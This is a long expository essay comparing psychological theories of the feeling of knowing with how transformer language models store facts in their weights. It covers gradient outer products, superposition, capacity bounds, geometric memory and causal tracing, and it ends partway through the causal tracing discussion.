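# What a memory trace is in a transformer, and whether it can be accessed directly

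## Human theories of knowing that you know, and the parts of a transformer

A memory trace is whatever persists between learning something and recalling it, and makes the recall possible. People who cannot recall a name often feel sure they know it, and they are right more often than chance. Psychologists call this judgment, that an answer is in memory even though it can't be recalled at the moment, the feeling of knowing. One explanation is that some part of the mind checks for the trace directly. According to rival explanations, people cannot detect the trace directly and infer that it is there from cues such as how familiar the question sounds.

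Like people, transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, answer factual questions and can give signs of whether they know an answer. But a transformer's facts are stored across billions of numbers that were adjusted together in training and have no effect until the model processes an input. It isn't obvious what would count as a trace in such a system, or what checking for one would involve. The distinction between checking and inferring comes from experiments on people, and its meaning is limited to what those experiments can establish.

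### Hart's procedure

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, introduced the method that most later studies follow. People first tried to answer general-information questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they failed, they predicted whether they would recognise the right answer if they saw it, and then they took a multiple-choice test. Hart ran the experiment twice, with 22 and then 16 people, and both times people predicted fairly well which of the failed questions they would get right on the test.

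Dozens of experiments have repeated the result, with children, older adults, capitals of countries and names of entertainers. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) reports that the accuracy is reliably above chance but far from perfect. In its first experiment, 32 students each took 21 questions they had just failed and ranked them by feeling of knowing. The rankings correlated with later recognition at a gamma of .29 (gamma is a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1). Some of the shortfall comes from the test, since people can guess or rule out the wrong options. So Nelson and colleagues also tried a test with no wrong options, in which they flashed the correct answer on a screen for about 27 milliseconds and lengthened the flash until the student could read it. Answers with a stronger feeling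 of knowing needed slightly fewer flashes (a gamma of −.16).

These correlations are small, but they need explaining. Schacter (1983), in *Feeling of Knowing in Episodic Memory*, treated the judgment as a way of expressing stored knowledge, like recall and recognition. If it is, that knowledge influenced the judgment even when people could not produce the answer. The obvious explanation is that the judgment has separate access to the memory store.

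### Trace access

Hart proposed this explanation, which psychologists came to call the trace-access theory. It divides answering a question into two stages. First, a monitor detects whether the answer's trace is in memory, without retrieving what the trace holds. If the monitor finds a trace, a separate search process tries to retrieve its contents. If it finds none, the person can say "I don't know" without searching. When someone has a strong feeling of knowing but can't produce the answer, according to the theory, the monitor has detected the trace but the search has failed. Hart thought such a monitor would be useful when memory is unreliable, because it would cut short useless searches and save people from relearning what they already had in memory.

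Koriat (1994), in *Memory's Knowledge of Its Own Knowledge*, explains the theory by comparison with a computer disk before rejecting it. The disk has a directory that lists the names and addresses of its files. To find out whether a file exists, the computer looks for its name in the directory without opening the file.

The comparison also helps with an old objection to monitors, which Koriat (2005), in *Knowing and the feeling of knowing*, states as a regress: if I know that I know because a monitor tells me, how does the monitor know? A computer's directory can list the stored files without a little person inside it, because the computer writes an entry every time it saves a file. A memory with a directory would need some counterpart to that step.

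Trace-access theory treats the two stages as independent, so it predicts that a feeling of knowing tracks the right answer even when the search goes wrong. Koriat once spent a day trying to recall the author of a book, sure that the name contained a W and an N and less sure of an S. A friend suggested Wason, which was wrong, but Koriat saw at once that the letters had come from it. He later recalled the right name, McKellar, which has none of the three letters. According to the theory, his strong feeling of knowing had been tracking McKellar all day. If the theory is wrong, the feeling may have come from Wason, as the letters did.

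Nelson and colleagues also describe a quantitative version of the theory. Each trace has a strength *s*, and there are two thresholds, a higher one *R* for recall and a lower one *F* for the feeling of knowing. When *s* is above *R*, the person recalls the answer. When *s* is between *F* and *R*, the person can't recall the answer but feels that it is there. When *s* is below *F*, the person feels that it is not there. More thresholds would give more grades of feeling. Nelson and colleagues note that the model is hard to test because nobody can measure *s* directly in a person. An earlier experiment by Nelson and others changed *s* by varying how thoroughly people learned the items. Judgments did not predict recognition for items that people had studied until they got them right once, but the correlation was .40 for items studied until four correct responses. This result fits a monitor that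 needs a fairly strong trace to work on, but it also fits the rival theories.

*A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) is less favorable to the idea of a monitor that can inspect a person's memory traces. It compared people's own judgments with the general difficulty of each question, measured by how often people in general answer it correctly. General difficulty predicted a person's later performance better than that person's own judgments did. A monitor with private access to the person's traces should have predicted it better. The finding does not rule out a monitor, but it implies that any such monitor is not very accurate.

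### Cue familiarity

The psychologist Lynne Reder proposed in 1987 that people judge whether they know an answer by how familiar the question's terms seem, not by anything about the answer itself. On this cue-familiarity theory, the familiarity of the terms produces a quick feeling of knowing before any search of memory begins. The person then uses that feeling to decide whether to search memory, give up, or work the answer out some other way. The feeling is usually right because people tend to know more about things they have often encountered.

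If so, making the question more familiar, but not the answer, should raise the judgment of knowing. Reder had people judge how common various words were, then used some of those words in general-information questions. This raised their quick judgments of knowing but not their chances of recalling or recognising the answers.

Arithmetic gives a cleaner case, because a person who has never seen a problem cannot have its answer in memory. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) showed people arithmetic problems and made them decide quickly whether they could retrieve the answer or would have to calculate it. People who had already seen 25 + 39 became more likely to say that they could retrieve the answer to 25 × 39, which was new to them. Their judgments depended on how often they had seen the parts of the problem. A later study from Reder's group found the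 same effect when people had too little time to find an answer, which makes it hard to argue that the early judgment comes only from starting to retrieve the answer.

*Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (Schwartz and Metcalfe, 1992) reports the most direct test of trace access, which strengthened the answers and the cues separately. People studied pairs of words in which the first word later served as the cue for the second. For some pairs, they had to generate the second word instead of reading it, which is known to make a word easier to remember. Separately, the experimenters showed them some of the cue words in advance. Generating the answers improved recall but didn't change feeling-of-knowing judgments, while seeing the cues in advance raised the judgments without improving recall. One of the paper's experiments departed from this pattern,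 and later summaries say only that strengthening the answer "generally" has no effect on the judgments. Still, if the judgments were based on the strength of the trace, they should have risen when the answers were strengthened, and on the whole they rose only when the cues were made more familiar.

### Accessibility

*How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) argues instead for the accessibility theory, in which retrieval is the only process. Even if an attempt to recall the answer fails, it may bring fragments to mind, such as a first letter, a sense that the word is short, or some memory of where it came up. The judgment of knowing reflects how many fragments come to mind and how easily. Retrieval doesn't reveal whether the fragments belong to the right answer, so wrong ones should strengthen the judgment too.

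That last prediction distinguishes the theory from similar ones. Earlier experiments had shown that the judgment rises with partial recall. In one, people memorised three letters, and positive judgments went from 32% when they recalled none to 73% when they recalled two. But the experimenter had made everyone report three letters and then counted the correct ones. Koriat objected that if people feel that they know because they have two letters right, we still have to explain how they know which letters are right.

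He changed the procedure accordingly. Thirty students at the University of Haifa each did 40 trials. A string of four consonants, such as TLBN, appeared for one second, and the student then spent 18 seconds naming ink colours. Next, the student reported as many letters as came to mind, scoring one point for each correct letter, or zero for the whole trial if any letter was wrong. Finally, the student estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, of picking the string out of a set of eight, and then took that test.

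The average judgment was 17.9 when students reported no letters, and 20.8, 40.1, 63.7 and 87.6 when they reported one, two, three and four letters, counting correct and wrong letters alike. When Koriat analyzed correct and wrong letters separately, the judgment rose with the number of correct letters (a correlation of .83) and, with correct letters held constant, with the number of wrong ones (.76). Success on the recognition test rose with correct letters (.61) but fell with wrong ones (−.52). On two trials, a student reported the complete string from the previous trial in the correct order, and the average judgment on those trials was 90.

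The feeling of knowing predicted recognition, with an average gamma of .55, even though wrong letters can inflate it. This was due to memory rather than the monitoring of memory, since 89% of the letters that came to mind were correct. The number of letters, whether right or wrong, predicted recognition about as well as the feeling did, with a gamma of .58. This figure is the strongest evidence against trace access, because it leaves none of the feeling's accuracy for a monitor to explain.

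Koriat first used strings of consonants seen 18 seconds earlier because they give a person nothing to reason from, but this limits what the results can show about facts learned years ago. Koriat (1995) then used general-knowledge questions and sorted them by how many people offered any answer, right or wrong. People who couldn't answer a question rated their chances of recognising the answer higher when more of the other participants had offered one. When asked which US state Yale University is in, none of the Israeli participants answered correctly, and 42% gave a wrong answer, naming nine different states. Those who gave no answer put their chances of recognising the right state at .45 on average, but the true figure was .08. On deceptive questions like this one, higher ratings went with worse recognition.

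One finding fits trace access better. In *Relating familiarity-based recognition and the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, Cleary showed people a list of single-word answers, then asked them general-knowledge questions, some of whose answers had been on the list. When people could not answer a question, they still rated how likely it was that the answer had been on the list, and their ratings were higher when it had. They had not seen the questions before, so the familiarity of the questions cannot explain this. Something about the unrecalled word influenced their ratings. An accessibility theorist can reply that a recently seen word produces more fragments, or produces them faster, and the experiment does not exclude this. It is hard to think of an experiment that would, as long as the only evidence about fragments is what people can report.

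### Familiarity first, then accessibility

The two inferential theories are easy to confuse because a familiar question tends to bring more to mind, so showing people its words in advance may raise both familiarity and accessibility. In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) set out to vary the two independently. In the model they proposed, familiarity acts early, and a person starts searching only if the question seems familiar enough. Only then can the amount that comes to mind affect the judgment.

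The questions came in sets of four. "Who composed the music for the ballet *Swan Lake*?" combines a familiar work with a large category, since most people can think of several composers. Asking for the choreographer of *Swan Lake* combines the same work with a smaller category. The other two questions asked for the composer and the choreographer of *The Legend of Joseph*, a ballet few of the participants had heard of. In the first experiment, 40 students tried to answer such questions and then estimated their chances of picking the right answer out of four. Their estimates averaged 49% for familiar works and 33% for unfamiliar ones, and 45% for large categories and 38% for small ones. Category size mattered mainly when the work was familiar, as the model predicts.

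The students did recall somewhat more answers to the questions with high judgments, which could mean they were detecting real traces. To check this, Koriat and Levy-Sadot looked separately at eight sets of questions that no participant had answered correctly, and found the same pattern. Recognition over all the questions was also close to guessing, at 28% with four options, so there can't have been many traces to detect.

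The evidence on timing is weaker. In a second experiment, 60 students bet on whether they would later choose the right answer from two. Half bet as soon as they had read the question, after about 2.2 seconds on average, and half had to wait until ten seconds had passed. The quick group bet yes on 60% of familiar questions and 22% of unfamiliar ones, a large effect of familiarity when there had been little time to search. Category size, which should not have mattered yet, also had an effect (48% against 35%), and it had a smaller one in a further experiment that pushed people to answer in 1.7 seconds. The gating pattern appeared only in the delayed group, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Koriat and Levy-Sadot concluded that accessibility comes in two forms. Some fragments arise automatically while a person is still reading the question, and others turn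 up only in a deliberate search. In the revised model, the earliest judgment already draws on both familiarity and the automatic fragments, which makes "before retrieval" a less definite moment than Reder's theory requires.

### What trace-access theory takes for granted

Psychologists have argued mostly about the monitor, but the theory also depends on four assumptions about what is being monitored.

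- A trace is a separate item. The monitor can find the trace for Canberra, or find it missing, without regard to what else is in memory.
- It is present when unused. The trace is there between one recall and the next, including when recall fails.
- It has a strength, which can be too low for recall and still high enough for the monitor.
- It can be detected without its content being produced. The monitor learns that the answer is there and does not learn what the answer is.

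Accessibility theory accepts some of these claims. Koriat's own model includes memory strength, and he accepts that people have more in memory than they can retrieve. In his model, a stronger trace also leads to a higher judgment, but it does so through the correct fragments it brings to mind. The two theories therefore disagree about how strength affects the judgment, and about whether it can do so without retrieval.

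They also suggest different pictures of storage. The monitor fits naturally with a filing cabinet, where each fact has its own place to look. Koriat remarked in 1993 that the single-process view fits better with connectionist models of memory, which are networks of simple units where many memories share the same connections and part of a pattern calls up the rest. He meant this to support his theory of people. Transformers belong to the same family of models.

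### The parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each token position has one running activation, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector, and each layer adds to it.

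A layer does two things. Attention moves information between positions. For each position it works out how much weight to give to that position and to each earlier one, takes a blend of information from them in those proportions, and adds the blend to the running activation. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") then works on each position by itself. It multiplies the running activation by a large matrix, puts each of the resulting numbers through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the outcome back in. If *x* is the running activation at some position when it enters a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

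*x*′ = *x* + Attention(*x* and the activations at earlier positions)

*x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′)

and *x*″ goes on to the next layer.

The weights are the numbers in all those matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers the model computes anew for each input. A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers, ending in a prediction of the next token.

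If each word in the prompt "The capital of Australia is" is one token, the running activation at "is" starts with information about only that word and its position. Through the layers, attention brings in information from "capital" and "Australia", and the MLP layers add to the activations at all five positions. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at "is" by another matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. "Canberra" gets the highest probability if the model has learned the fact, but "Sydney" may get it if the model has learned the fact badly. To write more than one token, the model adds the token it selects to the text and repeats the process.

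The psychologists' terms apply to a transformer fairly easily. The prompt is the cue. Retrieval is the part of the computation in which the prompt, acting on the weights, produces some or all of the answer, and an activation that now carries information about Canberra is a retrieval product. The trace is harder to locate. When a fact is learned in training, only the weights persist from the learning to the prompt, so the trace must be somewhere in them. Whether any part of the weights meets philosophers' criteria for a trace is a separate question.

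The monitor is even harder to match to a part of a transformer. No layer takes the weights as input. The weights have an effect only by multiplying the activations that pass through, so when someone asks the model whether it knows the capital of Australia, an ordinary forward pass produces the reply. "Direct access" to the trace could mean several things here. But two of the difficulties that slowed research on people are smaller, because researchers can record every activation at every layer, including partial information that never appears in the output, and can change the weights and run the same question again.

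## How training writes a fact into the weights

If the weights contain a trace of a fact, it came from training, and the arithmetic of training limits what form it can take. Most of a transformer's weights belong to linear layers. A linear layer multiplies an incoming vector *x* by a matrix *W* and outputs *y* = *Wx*. The two matrices in each MLP layer and the matrices in attention all work this way.

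### What one training step adds

During training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and a loss function measures how wrong the prediction is. Gradient descent then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In a linear layer, the weight in row *i* and column *j* has only one effect: it multiplies the *j*th number of the input and adds the result to the *i*th number of the output. The change to that weight is therefore a product of two numbers, the input *x*ⱼ and an error signal *e*ᵢ. The error signal is the slope of the loss with respect to output *i*, times minus the learning rate, so it gives the direction in which that output should move and how far. Over the whole matrix, the change is

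Δ*W* = *e* *x*ᵀ

This is the outer product of the two vectors, a matrix with *e*ᵢ*x*ⱼ in row *i* and column *j*. Every training input adds one, so the trained matrix is the initial matrix *W*₀ plus a long sum:

*W* = *W*₀ + Σ *e*ₜ*x*ₜᵀ

The formula is exact for plain gradient descent. Most language models are trained with variants such as Adam, which rescale the change to each weight separately, so a single step's update is not exactly an outer product.

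*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) derives the error signal for a single fact in a simplified model. The input is a vector for the fact's subject, which serves as its key, and each possible answer has its own vector. The error signal is proportional to the right answer's vector minus a weighted average of all the answers' vectors, where the weights are the probabilities the model currently gives them. If the model already gives the right answer nearly all the probability, the two vectors almost cancel and the training step adds almost nothing. A training step therefore writes a correction whose size depends on what the model has already learned.

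The sum can also be read from the other end. Applied to a new input *x*, the trained matrix gives

*Wx* = *W*₀*x* + Σ *e*ₜ(*x*ₜ · *x*)

The dot product *x*ₜ · *x* measures how much the new input overlaps with training input *t*, and it sets how much of the error signal from *t* goes into the output. This is the "dual form" of the layer. The mathematics dates from the 1960s, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) applied it to deep networks. The layer behaves exactly as if it had stored all its training inputs and applied attention to them, weighting each by its overlap with the new input. If the new input is perpendicular to all of them, what the layer has learned has no effect on the output.

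Irie and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and recorded every input to every linear layer, about 384,000 per layer, so they could see which training images the network drew on when it classified a new one. When the network classified a digit correctly, the class whose training images had the largest total weight in the last layer matched its answer 85% of the time. They also applied the method to a small language model of an older type, trained on Wikipedia articles. At the word "principal" in a sentence about a warship ("Her principal role was..."), the training passages with the highest weights were about other warships and had the same sentence structure, such as one beginning "Her secondary armament".

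In another experiment, Irie and colleagues trained the classifier first on digits and then on pictures of clothing. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%, although the sum still contained every digit's term. The classifier labelled one clear image of a 1 as a 3 because the image overlapped strongly with pictures of dresses, which had the label 3. Leaving the clothing terms out of the sum would restore the earlier performance, so they say that nothing is forgotten in the dual form and only retrieval fails. But the network stores only the total, so leaving terms out requires a separate list of them, which existed here only because the experimenters had kept one.

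In a deep network, the terms depend on each other too much for each to count as the trace of one training example. Each error signal depends on all the network's weights at the time, and so on every earlier example. Above the first layer, the inputs also depend on earlier training, because they come from lower layers that were still changing. The same sentence can reach an upper layer as different vectors early in training, later in training, and in the finished model. The dual form also describes only one linear layer at a time. Because there are nonlinear functions between the layers, the output of the whole network is not a sum over training examples in this sense.

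### Two facts in one matrix

Even a single layer with two facts causes trouble. Let the input have two numbers and the output one, so that *W* is a single row of two numbers. Fact A pairs the key (1, 0) with the value +1, and fact B pairs the key (0.6, 0.8) with the value −1. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, a large overlap. If the weights start at zero, one gradient step on both facts together (with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 1) adds each value times its key:

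*W* = (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8)

| Input | Part due to fact A | Part due to fact B | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), key of A | +1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| (0.6, 0.8), key of B | +0.6 | −1 | −0.4 |
| (0, 1), not stored | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

If only the sign matters, *W* recalls both facts correctly, though each weakens the other. *W* responds most strongly to (0, 1), which was never stored. That key overlaps a good deal with B's key and not at all with A's, so nothing cancels B's contribution. A strong response therefore doesn't show that a fact was stored. More training makes this worse. The weights that return exactly +1 and −1 for the two stored keys are (1, −2), and they return −2 for (0, 1).

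The example also shows how a later step depends on an earlier one. Suppose training takes one step on A and then one on B. After the step on A, the layer returns 0.6 for B's key, so the error signal for B is −1.6 instead of −1. The step on B gives *W* = (0.04, −1.28), which returns −1 for B and only 0.04 for A. Part of the term that training added for B cancels the effect of A.

*W* also doesn't determine which facts were stored. Storing (1, 0) with the value 0.4 and (0, 1) with the value −0.8 would produce the same (0.4, −0.8). In that case, (0, 1) is a stored key and its response is exactly right, while (0.6, 0.8) was never stored. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove something similar in *MLPs are Hebbians* for an MLP with one hidden layer. The MLP can be rewritten exactly as a memory of a set of inputs and the outputs it returns for them. This memory responds to any new input by adding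 up the stored outputs according to a measure of similarity. The inputs must be varied enough to exercise all the hidden units independently, but they need not come from the training data. We therefore can't conclude that a layer learned certain examples just because it can be written as a memory of them.

Suppose a system keeps the two facts as a list instead of adding them together: (1, 0) with +1, and (0.6, 0.8) with −1. It answers by linear attention, which multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the input and adds up the results. Its answers match those of *W* on every input, including 0.4, −0.4 and −0.8 for the three in the table. Yet each fact has its own entry in the list, which someone could find or delete, and no separate entry in *W*. Nobody could distinguish the two systems by their answers, so behaviour alone doesn't settle whether traces are separate items,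 as trace-access theory assumes. The match depends on reading the list linearly. A system that picked out the entry with the nearest key would return +1 and −1 for the stored keys, with no interference.

### How many facts fit

In two dimensions, even two facts interfere with each other. A real model has thousands of dimensions, and there two random directions are almost perpendicular. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, the dot product of two random directions is typically about 0.03, compared with 1 for a direction with itself. Suppose a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix holds 10,000 facts, each with a random key and a random answer vector. When the key of one fact comes in, that fact's term returns the right answer at full strength. The other 9,999 terms each add a small error, but the errors mostly cancel, and together they typically shift the score of a wrong answer by about 0.1. The right answer still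 scores highest, at close to 1, even though there are ten times as many facts as perpendicular directions. Storing many associations in the same weights by adding them together is called superposition, and the unwanted contributions are called interference, or cross-talk.

Garcia and colleagues measure the room that cross-talk leaves by the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and a rival's. A fact counts as stored if its margin is positive against every rival. For one MLP they construct, with random keys and answers, the smallest margin is at least

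1 − *C*√(*F* log *F* / *md*)

where *F* is the number of facts, *d* the length of the vectors, *m* the number of hidden units and *C* a constant. Since *md* is proportional to the number of weights, the MLP can store its facts with a number of weights proportional to *F* log *F*.

Apart from the constant, no design can do better, and the proof only needs counting. It appears both there and in an earlier paper from an overlapping group, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*. A model with *P* weights of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bP*) possible settings. If each of *K* keys can go with any of *V* answers, there are *V*^*K* possible sets of facts, and each set needs a setting of its own. So

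*P* ≥ *K* log₂ *V* / *b*

With 1,000 subjects and 1,024 possible answers, each fact takes 10 bits, so storing all 10,000 bits requires at least 625 16-bit weights. That is fewer weights than facts, so a model close to the minimum cannot give each fact its own weight. The bound assumes that the facts are unrelated, and facts that follow a pattern may take fewer bits. Real models need more than the minimum, but Dugan and colleagues cite several studies in which the number of facts a trained language model could hold grew with its size at the rate the bound allows.

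A network with enough weights could store each fact separately. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) constructs an MLP in which every possible pair of subject and answer has its own three hidden units, and the vectors for all subjects, relations and answers are exactly perpendicular. Someone could delete the three units for one pair and leave the other facts intact. However, this design needs three million hidden units for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers. Huang and colleagues note that a design with overlapping vectors needs far fewer weights.

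The efficient constructions show what an MLP can do, but training may not find the same solutions. In the design by Dugan and colleagues, the hidden units turn each key into a short code, and a final matrix expands the code into a vector that picks out the right answer. The code's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. When the answer vectors are well spread out, the number of weights the design needs grows at the minimum rate. Yet MLPs trained by gradient descent held the same facts with about one-twentieth as many weights. The best construction by Garcia and colleagues narrowed the gap, needing 6 to 10 times as many weights as trained MLPs.

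Both groups also found that a stored fact isn't always usable. In a transformer, attention seldom delivers exactly the key that the MLP has stored, because it mixes in information from other tokens. Garcia and colleagues put fact-storing MLPs into a one-layer transformer and gave it keys surrounded by irrelevant tokens. An MLP tested alone could recall every fact once the smallest margin was positive, but the transformer's accuracy lagged until the margins were well above zero. When margins are small, a fact can be in the weights and the model can still fail to recall it if the key is slightly off. This resembles the case that interested Hart, in which people cannot recall an answer that is in memory.

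### Interference between old and new facts

Cross-talk between facts also lowers accuracy in trained language models. Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, up to a million invented facts that placed locations in countries. The locations had either plausible names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, or random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both versions. Its accuracy on old facts that weren't part of this training fell by 39 percentage points with a million plausible names, but only by 0 to 4 points with identifiers, however many there were.

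They then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing pieces of the plausible names with pieces of identifiers. Before training, they measured how closely the model's vectors for each kind resembled its vectors for real cities. The average cosine similarity was 0.45 for identifiers, 0.58 and 0.64 for the mixtures, and 0.71 for plausible names. After the model had learned 10,000 facts of each kind, it had lost 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points on old facts, in the same order.

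The outer product predicts this order. A training step on a new fact changes the scores for an old subject in proportion to the dot product of the two subjects' keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece because the two keys overlap. An identifier's key hardly overlaps with Milan's, so learning that the identifier is in Greece does little harm to the answer for Milan. This account treats the whole network as one matrix and assumes that the keys stay fixed, so it predicts which facts training damages more, but not by how much. A wrong answer about Milan also does not prove that the old fact is gone. Kaplan and colleagues allow that interference may damage recall without erasing what the model knows.

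The size of a weight change poorly predicts which facts it will affect. When Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for moving its weights away from their earlier values, the loss stayed near 10 points, and a stronger penalty reduced it only by hindering the new learning. The formula suggests that this is because the size of the outer product depends on the new fact's key and error signal, while the damage also depends on the old key, which the penalty doesn't include.

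Garcia and colleagues found interference on a larger scale in a one-layer transformer that held 16,384 invented book–author facts. They changed 328 of them with an editing method that adds one outer product per changed fact. The model then recalled all the changed facts correctly, but under 1% of the others. The method was designed for single edits, so this is a harsh test. When they instead replaced the whole MLP with one trained from scratch on the revised list, the model recalled almost all the changed and unchanged facts correctly.

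### Facts in the arrangement of embeddings

These calculations treat the vectors for subjects and answers as arbitrary labels and put the facts in the matrix that connects them. But training also changes the vectors, including the embeddings, which the model looks up for each token before the first layer. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of memory. In its simplest form, an associative memory gives the answer *v* for a subject *u* the score Φ(*u*)ᵀ*W*Φ(*v*), where Φ(*u*) and Φ(*v*) are their embeddings and *W* contains one outer product per fact. A geometric memory uses the score Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*), with no matrix in between, so the facts are stored in how the embeddings are arranged.

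They tested the distinction with a graph in which many separate paths lead out from one central node. The transformer memorised which nodes were neighbours, each link being a separate fact, and practised naming the first node on a path when given the last. On paths it had not practised, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, it named the first node with up to 100% accuracy. An associative memory would have to look up one link after another, as many as ten in some graphs, with no training on the steps in between, and there is good reason to think this is extremely hard to learn. In the trained model, the embeddings of a path's first and last nodes lay close together, which reduces the problem to finding a nearby embedding. This clustering appeared even when the model had trained only on the links.

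Associative and geometric memory both fit the same facts. On very small graphs, an associative memory formed within two training steps, while a geometric one took about 100. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings, the same networks learned the facts associatively, which shows they had the capacity for it. The geometric memory is also not much more compact for graphs like these, and it is an open question why training ends up producing it. The researchers suspect that transformers mix the two, and they think the associative view is good enough for unrelated facts.

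The outer-product formula applies to embeddings too. An embedding table is a linear layer whose input is 1 for the current token and 0 for all the others, so each step changes only the current token's vector, by exactly the error signal. These keys never overlap, but the facts still mix through the error signals, because the direction one vector moves depends on where the others are at that moment. After many steps, a node's position reflects links it isn't part of, and two nodes may be close even though no training example linked them. This makes it even harder to point to the part of the memory that stores a particular link.

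*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to facts with a subject, a relation and an answer, such as a person's birthplace or occupation. It proves that a one-layer transformer can store all the answers about a subject, added together, in that subject's embedding, and use a small MLP to select the one needed. The embedding's length then only has to be proportional to the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. This design moves the facts from the MLP to the embedding table, but it needs about as many weights in total as other designs, so the counting bound still holds.

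Training produced solutions of this kind. When each pairing of 4,096 subjects and 16 relations had a random answer, the transformer learned every fact with embeddings of 128 numbers, but it needed 512 numbers when the embeddings were frozen at random values. The researchers then froze a trained model, made up a new set of random facts, and calculated embeddings that would hold the new answers in the same format. The old MLP answered many of the new questions correctly with no further training, which a store of the old facts could not have done.

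The two kinds of memory also fail differently, so a model's behaviour can give some evidence of how it stores facts. When the embeddings were too short to hold everything, around 80% of the geometric model's errors were right answers to a different question about the same subject, like giving a person's occupation when asked for their birthplace. The rate expected by chance is 0.37%. A model with frozen embeddings and about the same accuracy made this kind of error about half as often.

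For large pretrained models, the evidence is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear readouts to predict facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages from the activations of five language models at the last token of the name. The readouts performed well above chance in all five models, and best between about half and four-fifths of the way through the layers. In the one-layer transformer, the combined answers are in the embedding table, which consists of weights and so exists whether or not the model is asked a question. At a middle layer of a large model, the same arrangement is an activation that earlier layers computed from the name. It is a result of retrieval, and the weights that produced it could store the facts in either way.

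## Where a stored fact can be found in a trained model

For several years, the evidence seemed to favour a localist picture, in which each fact is stored in a particular layer or even a particular neuron. But if training stores facts by adding overlapping contributions to the same weights, any one fact might be hard to find.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

The picture began with a way of reading the MLP layer. Leaving out constant terms, the layer turns its input *x* into

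MLP(*x*) = Σ *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

where *k*ᵢ is a row of the first matrix, *v*ᵢ is the matching row of the second, and *f* is the nonlinear function between them. Each *k*ᵢ acts as a key and each *v*ᵢ as a value. The layer compares the running activation with every key and adds up the values, each multiplied by how well its key matched. One key with its value makes up one hidden unit, or neuron.

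Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied the keys and values of a trained model with 16 layers and 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked ten keys at random from each layer and collected the 25 pieces of training text that best matched each key. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the patterns mostly concerned wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", and in the upper layers they more often concerned a topic, such as television shows. The values in the upper layers had some connection with the next word. In up to 3.5% of cases, a value's top-ranked word was the one that followed its key's best match in the training text, against 0.0004% by chance.

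These patterns are not facts, and the layer's output is normally a blend of hundreds of values. In the experiment that made MLP layers known as memories, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of examples, the word ranked highest by the layer's total output was not the top-ranked word of any of its values. When one value's top word did match the output's, it was usually a common word like "the" or "of".

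In 2021 Damai Dai and colleagues took the idea further, proposing that individual "knowledge neurons" in the MLP layers express particular facts. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes this view alongside two competing ones, one placing knowledge mainly in attention and the other in circuits that connect attention and MLP layers.

### Causal tracing

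*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which finds the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. It uses three kinds of run on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers record the activation at every position and layer.
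2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the name's tokens. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they corrupt the name again but put back one activation from the clean run, at one position and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as normal.

The effect of the restored activation is the part of the lost probability that it brings back:

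effect = P(Seattle | name corrupted, activation restored) − P(Seattle | name corrupted)

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at the last token of the name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP layers' contribution at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects, but the answer has to be there by then anyway.

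A restored activation is a product of retrieval, so its effect shows that the name's last token already carries useful information by layer 15, but not which weights supplied it. To test the role of the weights more directly, Meng and colleagues restored the activation at some layer but held the outputs of the later MLP layers, at the same token, at their corrupted values. Restoring activations from the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring those from higher layers kept most of its effect. Recall must therefore depend on how the MLP layers in between process the name.

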